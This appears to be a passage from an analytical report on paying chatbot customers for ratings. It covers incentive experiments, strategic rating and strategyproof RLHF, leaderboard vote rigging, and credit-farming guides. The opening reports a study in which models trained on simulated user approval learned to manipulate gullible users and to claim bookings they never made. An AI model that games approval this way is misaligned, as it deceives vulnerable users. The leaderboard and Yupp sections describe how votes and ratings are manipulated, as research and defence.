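This was an early simulation, and its design made manipulation easy to learn. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and simulated approval was the model's main reward, whereas OpenAI and Meta combined customers' reactions with other signals. Conversations lasted only one or two turns. The models were small, although harmful behaviour also emerged in a larger one with 27 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the descriptions of gameable users hinted that they were gullible, but the researchers found the results didn't depend on this. The study involved no real users, partly because deliberately exposing people to a manipulative model would be hard to justify.

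Later work supports parts of the result. The false bookings resemble those in Kongsilp's 2026 simulation, where customers thanked a model for changes it had never made, although Kongsilp didn't test whether a model would single out vulnerable people. Among real users, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 Claude conversations, so a small vulnerable minority is realistic. The higher ratings for flagged conversations are only indirect evidence that these users might reward harmful advice often enough to train a model.

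A model can also fool hired raters, but it usually has no information about the particular person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When the rater is a customer, her conversation gives the model information about her, and a chatbot that remembers her earlier conversations has even more.

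## Does paying for ratings improve them, and does it matter if the payment is access?

A customer who rates an answer spends her own time, and nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. If one careful rating made the next version of a chatbot worth a thousandth of a cent more to each of its 100 million customers, the rating would be worth $1,000 in total, but the customer who gave it would get only a thousandth of a cent. Even if it took her only half a minute, she would have been better off doing something else, and so would every other customer.

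Economists call a benefit like this a public good. One person can enjoy it without leaving less for anyone else, and volunteers supply too little of it. In *The Market for Evaluations*, Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser (1999) applied the idea to opinions about products, proposing a computerized market in which people who wait for others' opinions pay those who go first. They saw the main burden as trying the product, since somebody has to read a dull article before warning others about it. They assumed that reporting the opinion afterwards took no effort. The reverse is closer to the truth for a chatbot. The subscriber already has her answer about the lease, but checking it well enough to rate it fairly takes time.

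In this market a rater can expect the same payment whatever she reports, so she gains nothing by lying. She also gains nothing by taking care, but Avery and colleagues assumed that effort was fixed. They noted that a market could reward effort by paying people whose opinions match others', but that this would create "Yes Men" who keep unusual opinions to themselves.

They also proved that their market couldn't simultaneously guarantee a balanced budget, equal prices for everyone who does the same thing, and voluntary participation. An AI developer faces an easier problem because it owns the improved model and can pay for ratings from the model's revenue. It still needs to know whether payment improves ratings or only produces more of them.

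### What more money gets from a hired crowd

In 2009, Mason and Watts published an early experiment on how pay affects work, using Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. They paid people to put shuffled traffic-camera images, taken two seconds apart, back in order. As The Penn Gazette describes it, they assigned each person to one of three pay levels without saying so. People on higher pay did more of the work but were no more accurate. Mason and Watts suggested that higher pay had also raised people's idea of what the work was worth, so they felt no more motivated than people on lower pay. In a later large experiment, reported in *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market*, pay tied to performance also strongly increased how much people did.

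Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, compared 14 social and financial schemes for motivating workers to analyse the content of some material, a task closer to rating answers. Most of the schemes had weak effects on quality. The ones that worked better combined money with a request to think about how other workers would respond. Such a request is useful when a question has a right answer, but it could do harm when the developer wants a customer's own opinion, because she would start reporting what she thinks other people like.

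The bonuses in that experiment were only $0.03 on top of $0.30. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) argue in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that this is one reason they had so little effect. In their main experiment, 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers looked for spelling mistakes in an article to which the researchers had added 20 typos. Everyone could earn $0.50. The researchers offered some workers another $1 if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found, and gave others the extra $1 unconditionally. Workers in both groups found about 1.3 more typos on average than workers who were offered no bonus. The conditional bonus cost less, with total pay averaging $0.97 per worker compared with $1.50.

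In a follow-up, a bonus of $0.05 had little or no effect. Larger bonuses helped, though with diminishing returns. A target of 25% of the typos worked about as well as a target of 75%. When workers had to find every typo that others had found, the improvement was no longer clear, perhaps because some gave up.

Workers also did better when they were unsure how much work would be enough. Those who had to find 25% of the typos that others found did much better than those who had to find five, although the two targets were nearly the same because the article had 20 typos. When the researchers guaranteed the basic payment to anyone who found a single typo, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer. Employers on Mechanical Turk can reject bad work, in which case the worker loses the payment and her record suffers, so many workers probably take some care even when nobody has mentioned a standard. A chatbot's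 customer has no such record to protect, and nothing happened when she clicked thumbs-up before.

Ho and colleagues then tried bonuses of $1 on other tasks:

| Task | Did workers who took longer do better? | Effect of the bonus on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | Yes | Better |
| Spotting differences between two images | Yes | Better |
| Transcribing handwriting | No | Little or none |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No | None |

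The handwriting was mostly easy, and workers got 95% of the words right without a bonus, so there was little to improve. They got only 75% of the spoken words right, but a bonus didn't help them understand an accent. Ho and colleagues conclude that a bonus improves quality only where more effort does. They recommend a small trial at fixed pay to see whether people who spend longer do better. That link wouldn't prove that spending longer improves the work, since keener workers may also be more able, but the trial costs little.

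Rating the answer about the lease involves both kinds of task. By reading more closely, the subscriber may notice that the answer missed a clause, much as a worker notices a typo, but a bonus can't help her make a legal judgment that is beyond her ability. A developer that pays customers to rate carefully should therefore expect ratings to improve mainly on the parts of an answer that those customers can check.

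### When a small payment is worse than none

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, found that people who got a small payment could do worse than people who got nothing. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa a reasoning test of 50 questions, chosen so that the score would depend mostly on effort. Every student got 60 shekels for coming. There were four groups, which differed in what they earned for each correct answer:

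| Payment per correct answer | Average correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekel | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

Among the paid students, higher pay improved scores, at least up to 1 shekel. But students paid 0.1 shekel did worse than unpaid ones, and much of the gap came from students who hardly tried. The 1998 version of the paper lists every score, and eight of the 40 students paid 0.1 shekel got nothing right, compared with four of the unpaid. Among students who scored at least 16, the averages were 30.7 and 33.1, a difference small enough to be chance. Even the full gap is fairly weak evidence that the small payment lowered scores, because a difference that large would occur about 9% of the time if the payment had no effect.

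The researchers found the same pattern among high-school students who collected for charity door to door in pairs. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, pairs paid a sum equal to 1% of their collection averaged 154, and those paid 10% averaged 219. The shortfall at 1% was again only weakly significant across all pairs, but it was clear among the ten best pairs in each group, so students who gave up weren't the only cause.

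Gneezy and Rustichini think that offering money changes how people see a task. Students who collect for charity unpaid may see it as a good deed, but if they get 1% of the donations, they may see it as a badly paid job. The researchers also found that most people who set the pay don't expect this. They offered 53 other students 1 shekel for each correct answer a test-taker gave, and asked whether they would pass on a tenth of it as an incentive. Of these students, 46 chose to pay, and so gave up money for what was probably a worse result.

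Small payments don't always backfire. The $0.05 bonus for finding typos did little good but no obvious harm, and *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market* found no difference between high and low performance pay. But those workers had come to Mechanical Turk or a similar site to earn money, not to do a good deed, so a small payment couldn't weaken their wish to help. Unpaid customers who click thumbs-down to help improve a chatbot are more like the charity collectors. If a developer offered them a credit worth a fraction of a cent, it might lose some of its most willing raters. It would risk less with other customers, since most hardly rate at all.

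### When customers get coupons and rebates

Studies of hired workers can tell a developer only so much about customers, who came for the product and not the pay. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2023) analyses an experiment in which Airbnb, the short-term rental site, tested paying its own customers for reviews. The experiment ran from April 2014 to May 2016 and covered about 655,000 homes that had no reviews yet. If a guest hadn't written a review eight or nine days after leaving, Airbnb sent a reminder. For a randomly chosen half of the homes, the email also offered a $25 coupon in exchange for a review. The coupon was an access credit, which the guest had to use within a year on a stay costing at least $75.

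Of the guests offered a coupon, 37.1% wrote a review, compared with 24.2% of those who got only the reminder. The average rating fell slightly, from 4.48 stars to 4.41. If the coupon didn't change what guests who would have reviewed anyway wrote, the extra reviews averaged about 4.3 stars, and 49% of them gave five stars, compared with 63% of the reviews without a coupon offer.

The lower ratings are unsurprising, because satisfied customers tend to review more on sites like Airbnb, and payment brought in more of the lukewarm ones. With BlenderBot, dissatisfied users were more likely to give ratings, so payment would presumably have raised the average. Several earlier experiments that Fradkin and Holtz cite also found that rewards and reminders made reviews more representative.

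Airbnb's coupon reduced the selection bias but didn't remove it. Even with a coupon on offer, guests who had complained about their stay were less likely to review it than other guests. The coupon also appealed most to people on a budget. Reviewed stays in the coupon group had cost about $34 less, on average, than those in the other group.

The new reviews were also less reliable individually. Among reviews with the same number of stars, those for which Airbnb had offered a coupon were associated with worse stays. Some guests may have given four stars out of politeness or because they were in a hurry, but the experiment can't show whether they did. A developer that only wants to know its overall approval might accept less reliable ratings to get a more representative group of raters. That tradeoff is worse for a reward model, which has to learn from individual ratings which answers are better.

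Airbnb's customers did not seem to benefit either. A home that got a review because of the coupon had about 9% more bookings over the next 120 days, but these were shorter, and neither nights nor revenue detectably increased. People who later stayed in homes from the coupon group booked about 1% fewer nights on Airbnb over the following year, which suggests that their stays had been slightly worse.

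The coupons failed to raise revenue partly for reasons specific to Airbnb. Most homes soon got a review anyway, and the coupon brought the typical first review forward by only six days. The site also hid star ratings until a home had three, then showed the average rounded to the nearest half star, so one extra rating seldom changed what a guest saw. A chatbot developer can use every rating it receives, and many of its customers' questions will never get a rating without payment. The finding that revenue didn't rise therefore applies less well to chatbots than the finding that paid reviews were individually less reliable.

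Who gives the reward may matter too. Airbnb paid guests for reviews of their hosts, while sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, could offer their own buyers a rebate for feedback. Fradkin and Holtz (2021), in *More Reviews May Not Help*, an earlier version of their paper, report that Li, Tadelis and Zhou showed that the rebate offer could itself be a sign of quality. A seller who expects complaints has little reason to pay for feedback. A developer gains less from a signal like this, because other customers don't see a chatbot's thumbs ratings.

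Fradkin and Holtz also cite Cabral and Li, who worry that buyers may repay a seller's rebate with a kinder review. A developer that pays for ratings of its own model is in the seller's position, so its customers have more reason to be kind than Airbnb's guests did. The same worry applies when companies send out free products in exchange for reviews, because the reviewer has received a gift from the company she is judging. She also might not have bought the product herself, in which case even an honest review could mislead the people who would.

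### How much a careful rating has to be worth

Neither Airbnb's coupon nor a free product rewards care, unless somebody checks the review. A short calculation shows how large a credit has to be when somebody does. Say that a careful rating takes a customer 30 seconds and a careless one takes a second and a half. If her time is worth $24 an hour, they cost her $0.20 and $0.01. The developer catches half of all careless ratings and withholds the credit when it does. If the credit is worth C to her, she can expect to gain

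careful rating: C − 0.20

careless rating: 0.5 × C − 0.01

Care pays better once half of C is at least $0.19, so the credit must be worth at least $0.38 to her.

A smaller credit may leave the developer worse off than offering nothing. If the credit is worth $0.10, a careful rating leaves the customer 10 cents worse off and a careless one earns her 4 cents on average, so she will click without reading. The same is true of any credit worth between $0.02 and $0.38, so a developer that starts with a small credit to save money is likely to get many careless ratings. Gneezy and Rustichini's students did badly on small payments because some of them stopped trying, but here the customer also submits more ratings when she tries less.

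More generally, the credit has to be worth at least

(cost of care − cost of carelessness) / (share of careless ratings rejected − share of careful ratings rejected)

The second share matters because any check will sometimes reject an honest, careful rating.

| Careless ratings rejected | Careful ratings rejected | Credit must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | $0.21 |
| 50% | none | $0.38 |
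| 50% | 10% | $0.48 |
| 10% | none | $1.90 |

A single known-answer question with two choices can catch at best about half of careless ratings, because a random click is right half the time. A developer can't make every rating a known-answer question, because it would learn nothing new. If one rating in ten is a test and a customer who fails it loses only the credit for that rating, she loses credit for just 5% of her careless ratings. The credit would then have to be worth $3.80. If she instead loses the credits for all ten ratings, the figure falls back to $0.38, but a careful customer who makes one honest mistake on a test also loses ten credits.

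A customer's behaviour depends on whether she believes her ratings are checked. Ho and colleagues build this into their model of a worker, who weighs each payment by how likely she thinks she is to get it and then subtracts the cost of the effort. A customer who thinks nobody checks will be careless however much she is paid. If she wrongly thinks somebody does, she may take care until she notices that her careless ratings earn just as much.

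Customers have one advantage over hired raters in this calculation because they read the answer anyway. If the subscriber has already read the answer about her lease for her own reasons, a careful rating might cost her only another $0.05, and a credit worth $0.08 would be enough. The advantage disappears if she makes up a question only to earn the credit, because reading the answer is then part of the cost. Yupp's scratch cards, which usually paid 25 cents at most, would in that case have been too small to make her careful.

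The figures here are invented, and the calculation is theoretical. Experiments with hired workers support parts of it, since tiny bonuses barely improved quality and workers with guaranteed pay were less careful. Airbnb's experiment doesn't test it, because Airbnb gave the coupon for any review, good or bad.

### What changes when the payment is access

Everything in the calculation depends on what the credit is worth to the customer, which for access varies with how much she uses the product. Take a credit that buys $1 of use:

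| Customer | Worth to her | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer who would otherwise buy more | $1.00 | Rates carefully |
| Student who sometimes hits her limit | $0.40 | Rates carefully, but only just |
| Subscriber who seldom comes near her limit | $0.10 | Clicks without reading |
| Subscriber who never reaches it | Nothing | Ignores the offer |

A cash payment of $0.38 would have made all four careful, if their time is worth the same. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), which covers paying participants in studies of AI-assisted decision-making, recommends incentives that fit both the study's goals and the participants' motives. Access fits heavy users' motives well but everyone else's badly. Airbnb's results support the idea that the reward affects who responds, since its coupon drew guests who were more careful with money. They don't show that guests who valued the coupon less wrote more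 careless reviews.

Access also loses value as a customer earns more of it. The first few credits let the programmer finish the job she is working on, but the fiftieth may buy queries she has no use for. Suppose her first credit is worth $0.50 to her and the value falls steadily to nothing at the hundredth. She will rate carefully about 24 times, until a credit is worth less than $0.38. She will then give another 72 or so ratings without reading the responses, until a credit isn't worth the effort of clicking. Three-quarters of her ratings would be careless. A monthly limit of 24 paid ratings would prevent this, but the right limit differs between customers, and the developer can only guess it from how much each one uses the product. Cash loses value much more slowly, so a person paid in cash has less reason to become careless partway through the month.

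Access appeals to developers mainly because it may cost them less to provide than it is worth to the customer. If $1 of use costs the developer $0.30 to provide, it can get a careful rating from the student in the table for $0.30, compared with $0.38 in cash. It saves nothing on the programmer, because she would have bought that $1 of use, and giving it away costs the developer a full dollar of revenue. Access is therefore a cheap way to pay customers who want more use but wouldn't pay full price for it, but it is expensive when given to the keenest customers, who would have bought it anyway.

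Airbnb's coupons probably cost it much less than their face value. If everyone in the coupon group who wrote a review got a coupon, Airbnb gave out about 122,000, with a total face value of about $3 million. Fradkin and Holtz had no data on how many guests used theirs, but their best guess is that the programme cost about $250,000, or 8% of the face value. By that estimate, each extra review cost Airbnb about $6. About two-thirds of the coupons went to people who would have written a review after a plain reminder, so the cost per extra review would have been lower if Airbnb could have paid only the guests who needed persuading.

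A low cost can also mean that customers didn't value the payment much. A coupon costs the company nothing if the guest never redeems it. If customers expect to forget their credits or let them lapse, the credits will not make them rate more carefully.

Customers may also be able to sell their access, for example by letting someone else use their account, which makes credits valuable even to people who have no use for them. If the subscriber who never reaches her limit could sell a $1 credit for $0.30, she would go from ignoring the offer to rating answers without reading them. At $0.50 she would gain enough to rate carefully, but neither she nor people who opened accounts only to earn credits would have a reason to ask real questions. A developer that forbids resale loses some potential raters and keeps out many of the careless ones. This is again a prediction from the effort calculation,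 and it assumes the developer can enforce the ban.

A customer who gets something from a developer might return the favor out of goodwill, either by taking more care, which would improve the ratings, or by giving kinder ratings, which wouldn't. The evidence about care is mixed. In an experiment by Gilchrist and others on the freelance site oDesk, cited by Ho and colleagues, people who accepted a job at $3 an hour and then got an unexpected raise to $4 did better work than people hired at $4. But when Ho and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers a surprise bonus for spotting differences between images, they did no better than workers who knew the full payment in advance.

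A developer relying on goodwill could give customers credits first and ask for ratings afterwards. Gneezy and Rey-Biel compared unconditional gifts with payment on completion. Barcelona School of Economics' *Where is the incentive sweet spot?* reports that a larger share of people responded as the conditional payment rose, and that the better method depends on how many responses a company needs and what each kind of payment costs it. These results concern response rates, but a developer also has to worry about whether customers who are grateful for the credits will rate honestly.

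Kindness matters less when customers compare two answers from the same developer, because a kind customer is generous to both answers, just as a harsh one is severe on both. Carelessness is still a problem, since a customer can pick an answer without reading either one as quickly as she can click thumbs up or down.

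## Do customers rate strategically to get the model or the credits they want?

A customer may rate strategically either to change how the model behaves in future or to earn more credits. As more people rate the model, her influence on it shrinks, but a credit is worth just as much to her.

### How far one customer can push a model

Suppose a developer asks five customers how warm its chatbot should sound on a scale from 0 to 10, and uses the average of their answers. They want levels of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If they all answer honestly, the developer sets the warmth to 5. But if the customer who wants 8 reports 10, the average rises to 5.4, which is closer to the level she wants but further from what three of the other four want.

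Her exaggeration would achieve nothing if the developer used the median, which is the middle report. The reports would be 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10, and the median would still be 5. She could move it only by reporting less than 5, which would make the chatbot colder. Nobody else can gain by lying either, as long as each customer prefers a level closer to her own ideal. Economists call such a rule strategyproof.

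A drawback of the median is that it ignores how far people are from the middle. If three customers want 5 and two want 10, the median is 5, although the average is 7.

An exaggerated report moves even an average less when there are more customers. Raising a report by 2 points raises the average by 0.4 with five customers, by 0.02 with a hundred and by two millionths of a point with a million. Few people would bother to lie for such a small effect. But even a popular chatbot can have few raters on a particular subject. If only twenty customers ever rate answers about leases in their country, each of them has considerable influence on what the reward model learns about leases.

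Customers also have more influence when they act together. If 100,000 of a million customers each give a rating 2 points too high, the average rises by 0.2, half the rise that one person causes by doing the same in a group of five.

A personalised model gives a customer much more control over the answers she gets, but not always a reason to lie. If she wants a warmth level of 8 and the developer gives her whatever level she reports, reporting 10 gets her answers that are warmer than she wants. However, a developer with few ratings from each customer may blend them with everyone else's. If it gives equal weight to her report and to a general average of 5, reporting 8 gets her 6.5, while reporting 10 gets her 7.5, which is closer to what she wants.

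### Why one-click choices don't solve the problem

Customers usually click thumbs up or down or pick the better of two answers, rather than report a warmth level, and nobody can exaggerate a single choice between two answers. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that people do best by voting honestly if they vote on each decision separately and their votes record only which option they prefer. The proof assumes that a person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of an answer's features.

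In ordinary training, a vote on one pair of answers also affects how the reward model scores others, so a customer can still gain by voting against an answer she prefers. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), standard training can act like a Borda count, a voting rule that rewards this kind of lie.

In a Borda count, an answer earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another. Suppose three customers prefer A to B to C, and two prefer B to A to C. If everyone ranks honestly, A gets 8 points, B gets 7 and C gets none. But if the two customers who like B best still rank it first and pretend to prefer C to A, A drops to 6 points, C gets 2 and B wins with 7, even though most customers prefer A.

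Wojtowicz and colleagues also analyse a rule that picks one customer at random and gives everyone the model she wants. A customer's report matters only if the rule picks her, and then she gets what she asked for, so she has no reason to lie. Instead of holding the lottery, the developer can build a single model that gives each customer the same satisfaction she would get from the lottery on average.

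### What it costs to make honesty pay

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied how much damage strategic raters can do to training. They too assume that satisfaction is a weighted sum of features, and that the developer wants the highest average satisfaction. One of their examples has two raters and two possible answers. If the features are warmth and brevity, and each rater cares about only one of them, it looks like this:

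| | Warmth | Brevity | Satisfaction of warmth lover | Satisfaction of brevity lover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

With honest ratings, the developer chooses A. But the warmth lover can rate as though she disliked brevity as much as she likes warmth. Her apparent satisfaction with A then falls to 0, which lowers A's total to 0.5, so the developer chooses B. Her actual satisfaction rises by 0.25, and the other rater's falls by 0.5.

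The researchers prove that raters can manipulate two existing methods for learning from people who disagree. With one method, a single strategic rater can in the worst case make the resulting model almost worthless, however many honest raters there are. She does this by feigning a strong opinion about a feature that no one, including her, cares about. The researchers constructed this case to show what is possible, so it doesn't indicate how much harm a typical strategic rater would do.

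Preventing manipulation altogether can also lower average satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k raters, any strategyproof method may, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

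The median avoids this result only if we also assume that the developer can adjust each feature independently, for example by making answers warmer without making them longer. The researchers' method estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature, then takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it looks for the model that does best under a pessimistic reading of those medians. A rater can still gain a little by lying, but the limit on her gain halves if she gives four times as many ratings.

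The method sacrifices some performance because the median isn't the average that the developer wants to maximize. Leaving out constants and a term for how well the ratings cover the model's possible behaviour, the shortfall is at most about

√(d / k) + k × √(d / n)

where d is the number of features, k the number of raters and n the number of ratings from each. The first part shrinks as raters join, but the second grows. If the number of raters doubles, each must give four times as many ratings to keep the second part the same. This suits a developer with forty contractors who each rate thousands of answers. With a million customers who each click a few times a year, the formula guarantees almost nothing. It also assumes that raters judge a fixed set of comparisons, whereas customers write their own prompts and choose which answers to rate.

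Other researchers get different results by changing the problem. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that limits what a group can gain by lying, though it isn't fully strategyproof. Under this method, each group does best to name its true favourite. In *The Alignment Game* (2025), two parties repeatedly select the outputs on which a model trains, and neither can gain by misreporting its preferences. This result doesn't contradict the examples above, which use other rules for combining people's opinions.

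### Rewarding accuracy and charging for influence

A developer could also give more weight to raters who have been right before. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, have raters state the probability that one answer is better than another. The developer later observes which answer was really better and reduces each rater's weight according to her squared error:

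new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

where α sets how harshly the developer punishes errors. A rater who thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being better can expect a squared error of 0.21 if she reports 70%, and 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100%. With 100 raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.2. If all her opinions were like this one, she would end up with nearly seven times as much weight by being honest.

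When raters want as much weight as possible in the developer's decisions, each wants her own report to be the median, so she reports what she expects the others to report. The median rewards honesty in the warmth example only because those customers care about which chatbot they get, not whose report the developer uses.

The method also requires the developer to learn the right answer eventually, and the developer may never find out whether the answer about the lease was right. Hao and Duan propose learning the right answer from customers' experience with the model. That could keep hired raters honest, but it would be circular if the raters were those same customers. Hao and Duan tested the method only in simulations, with randomly generated preferences.

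Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, would instead charge each rater for the harm that her report does to the others. The principle also works in the warmth example if a customer's dissatisfaction is the squared distance between the warmth she wants and the warmth she gets. Without the customer who wants 8, the developer would choose 4.25, the average of the other four. Her choices are:

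| Her report | Resulting warmth | Her dissatisfaction | Her charge | Her total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (honest) | 5 | 9 | 2.25 | 11.25 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 6.76 | 5.29 | 12.05 |

Exaggerating gets her a warmer chatbot, but the charge rises by more than her dissatisfaction falls, so she does better to be honest.

Park and colleagues also give an example in which a large number of honest raters doesn't stop one person from getting the result she wants. She believes an answer has a 60% chance of being the better of two, and everyone else believes it has a 20% chance. The developer takes the lowest probability that anyone assigned to each answer and rescales the two to add up to 100%. If everyone reports honestly, this answer gets 33%. If she reports 87% instead, it gets 60%, which matches her own opinion, however many people disagree with her. How much other raters reduce one person's influence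 therefore depends on how the developer combines the ratings.

The scheme assumes that raters can state probabilities and that the developer can measure satisfaction in the same units as the charge and has the power to impose it. Park and colleagues suggest that a government might impose the charge through taxes, or a large AI company through negative payments. A customer charged for clicking thumbs-down would presumably stop clicking. The developer could pay her a fixed credit for rating and subtract the charge from it, but with a million raters her charge would normally be too small to notice.

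*Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that research on raters' incentives typically assumes professionals under contract. It proposes a way to filter and weight ratings from unvetted users, based on differences in performance between models. The method may help a developer find users whose ratings are informative, but it doesn't explain why the others rated as they did.

### What people do when they know an algorithm is learning from them

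The closest behavioural evidence comes from recommender systems, which choose songs, videos or products for each user. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it and analysed data from 657 of them. Participants listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip each song. The researchers told half of them that the system would recommend music to them personally at the end, and the other half that it was learning what people in general like.

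Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would rely more on their likes and dislikes, and others read that it would rely more on how long they listened. A third group was told neither. The player actually played random songs in both sessions, so the groups differed only in their beliefs about the algorithm.

People who thought likes and dislikes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered. People who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm more.

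Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. But people who read about listening time rated 3.0 fewer songs than people who read nothing, although their instructions didn't mention ratings. They had apparently assumed that likes usually matter, and put less effort into rating when they learned that something else mattered more.

The participants who rated more songs may still have meant every like and dislike, and the experiment couldn't compare their ratings with their true opinions. The evidence of misleading behaviour comes from a survey afterwards, in which nearly half said they change their behaviour to influence the algorithms they use in everyday life. Some avoid clicking on things they enjoy because they don't want too many similar recommendations, so a platform that tracks their clicks would infer that they dislike those things.

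The promise of recommendations led frequent users of music services to rate 4.7 more songs and infrequent users to rate 1.5 more. If chatbot customers behave the same way, an offer of access credits, which attracts heavy users, would also attract the customers most interested in steering the model.

Chatbot customers have less need to steer with ratings, though. A listener tired of sad songs has few ways to tell the service except by skipping them, while the subscriber with the lease can type "keep it short" and get a shorter answer at once. No published experiment appears to have tested whether chatbot customers give ratings they don't believe in order to change the model. The music experiment makes it plausible that they would rate more if they thought their ratings affected their own chatbot. A company that changes the notice beside its thumbs buttons may therefore get more or fewer ratings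 even if the answers stay the same.

### How few votes can move a leaderboard

Public leaderboards show that a few votes can change a close result even when millions of people have voted. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched past Arena data for the votes that most affected the order of models. Removing 0.003% of the votes, equivalent to one or two in 50,000, changed which model came first.

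These votes were not necessarily dishonest. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, and the result mainly shows that the top models were almost tied. Rankings based on experts' ratings of MT-Bench answers were considerably more robust.

Manipulating a leaderboard can take hundreds or thousands of added votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated this with 1.7 million past votes from Arena. Lifting a model to first place took 696 added votes from second place and 3,127 from fifth. Near the bottom, where models have fewer votes, 381 were enough to raise a model four places. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) also found, in a simulation of similar size, that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank.

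*Exploring and Mitigating* showed that researchers could identify a chosen model's unnamed answers more than 95% of the time. The researchers reported the weakness to Arena in August 2024 and worked with it on defences. Arena said at the time that it knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

The defences make it harder for a cheat to create accounts or cast votes. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test to block automated programs. A manipulator also has to go through many comparisons in which the chosen model doesn't appear. In the simulation, those 696 votes took about 45,000 comparisons, which gives a platform a lot of activity to detect.

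The researchers also tested a check for accounts whose votes differ from the usual pattern. It caught crude manipulation but missed accounts that otherwise voted like everyone else. It worked better when the platform published slightly inaccurate scores, because cheats who copied those scores were easier to detect, but this made the leaderboard less useful to honest visitors. Requiring logins also has a drawback, since people may vote differently when they are no longer anonymous. No check will reliably stop someone who can afford to hire many real people to vote.

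A company has more reason to manipulate votes on a leaderboard than a customer has to rate a chatbot strategically. The company can gain publicity and sales if its model moves up a place, and it can see immediately whether it succeeded. A customer who wants a warmer chatbot can't tell whether her rating had any effect. The leaderboard results are more relevant to customer ratings when a developer uses customers' votes to choose between two nearly equal versions of its model, because a small organized group could then decide the outcome.

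### Rating for the credits

A customer who cares only about credits gains by rating as many answers as she can and by producing whatever the developer takes as a sign of quality.

Advice on rating strategically appeared within weeks of the launch of Yupp, the site that paid people to compare chatbots. *The Ultimate Guide to Contributing Value to Yupp.ai* (2025), written for other users, recommends 10 to 20 "thoughtful comparisons" a day. It tells readers to always pick a winner, which hides ties. It also suggests comments such as "Model A demonstrated greater factual accuracy", which a person could paste under almost any pair of answers without checking any facts.

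The guide tells its readers to contribute honestly, and some of its advice would improve their feedback. But it also teaches them how to look like good raters, whether or not they are. It recommends referring "real friends or well-maintained secondary accounts" to the site, and making small, regular withdrawals because large volumes look artificial.

Yupp's terms gave people a reason to open second accounts. If a round of rating earned 7.5 cents after the cost of the prompt, as estimated earlier from the usual prizes, 20 rounds a day would bring in about $45 a month, close to the $50 limit on withdrawals. Anyone who wanted to withdraw more needed another account. According to *Yupp.ai Review*, a user's write-up of the site, a new account also came with a joining bonus of 5,000 credits, or $5, after which earnings slowed sharply. Opening an account therefore paid far better than rating answers,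 provided Yupp didn't detect the duplicate and the user could meet the conditions for withdrawing.

The guide shows what one person advised, but not whether Yupp's users did it. Nobody has published the share of Yupp's ratings that came from duplicate accounts, careless users or bots. The large AI developers' programmes can't provide this kind of evidence either, because they mostly pay for data rather than ratings.

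Similar schemes have had to deal with the same behaviour. Pubby, a service that helps authors get reviews of their books, can suspend users for offences including writing reviews with AI, submitting false reviews, creating several accounts and abusing free trials. Pubby has presumably met these problems or expects to, but its rules don't show how common they are.

Companies can also use credits to get favourable ratings. *200 AI Credits for a Review*, a complaint on a software developers' forum, describes an app that offered AI credits to customers who reviewed it in Shopify's app store. Another poster replied that Shopify doesn't allow this, and the first had already reported the app three times without result. An AI developer that trains on ratings needs accurate ones, unlike the app's maker, who wanted good publicity. But a customer may not see the difference and may assume that praise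 is the safer way to get her credits.

Automation makes the problem worse because a program can submit far more ratings than a person has time for. If a credit is worth $0.10 and a check catches half of all careless ratings, a program that submits 1,000 of them earns $50. If the developer raises the credit to $0.40 to encourage honest customers to be careful, the program earns $200. Customers can also have a chatbot write plausible prompts and comments, so a written explanation no longer shows that a person has thought about the rating.

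False ratings do more harm to a reward model when they follow a pattern. Suppose honest customers prefer answer A 73% of the time, and 30% of all ratings are random clicks. A's share falls to 66%. The reward model will underestimate how much better A is, but it will still rank A first. Now suppose that 30% of ratings always go to the longer answer instead, because length is the easiest thing to judge at a glance. A longer answer that honest customers prefer only 40% of the time will win 58% of the comparisons, and the reward model will learn to favour length.

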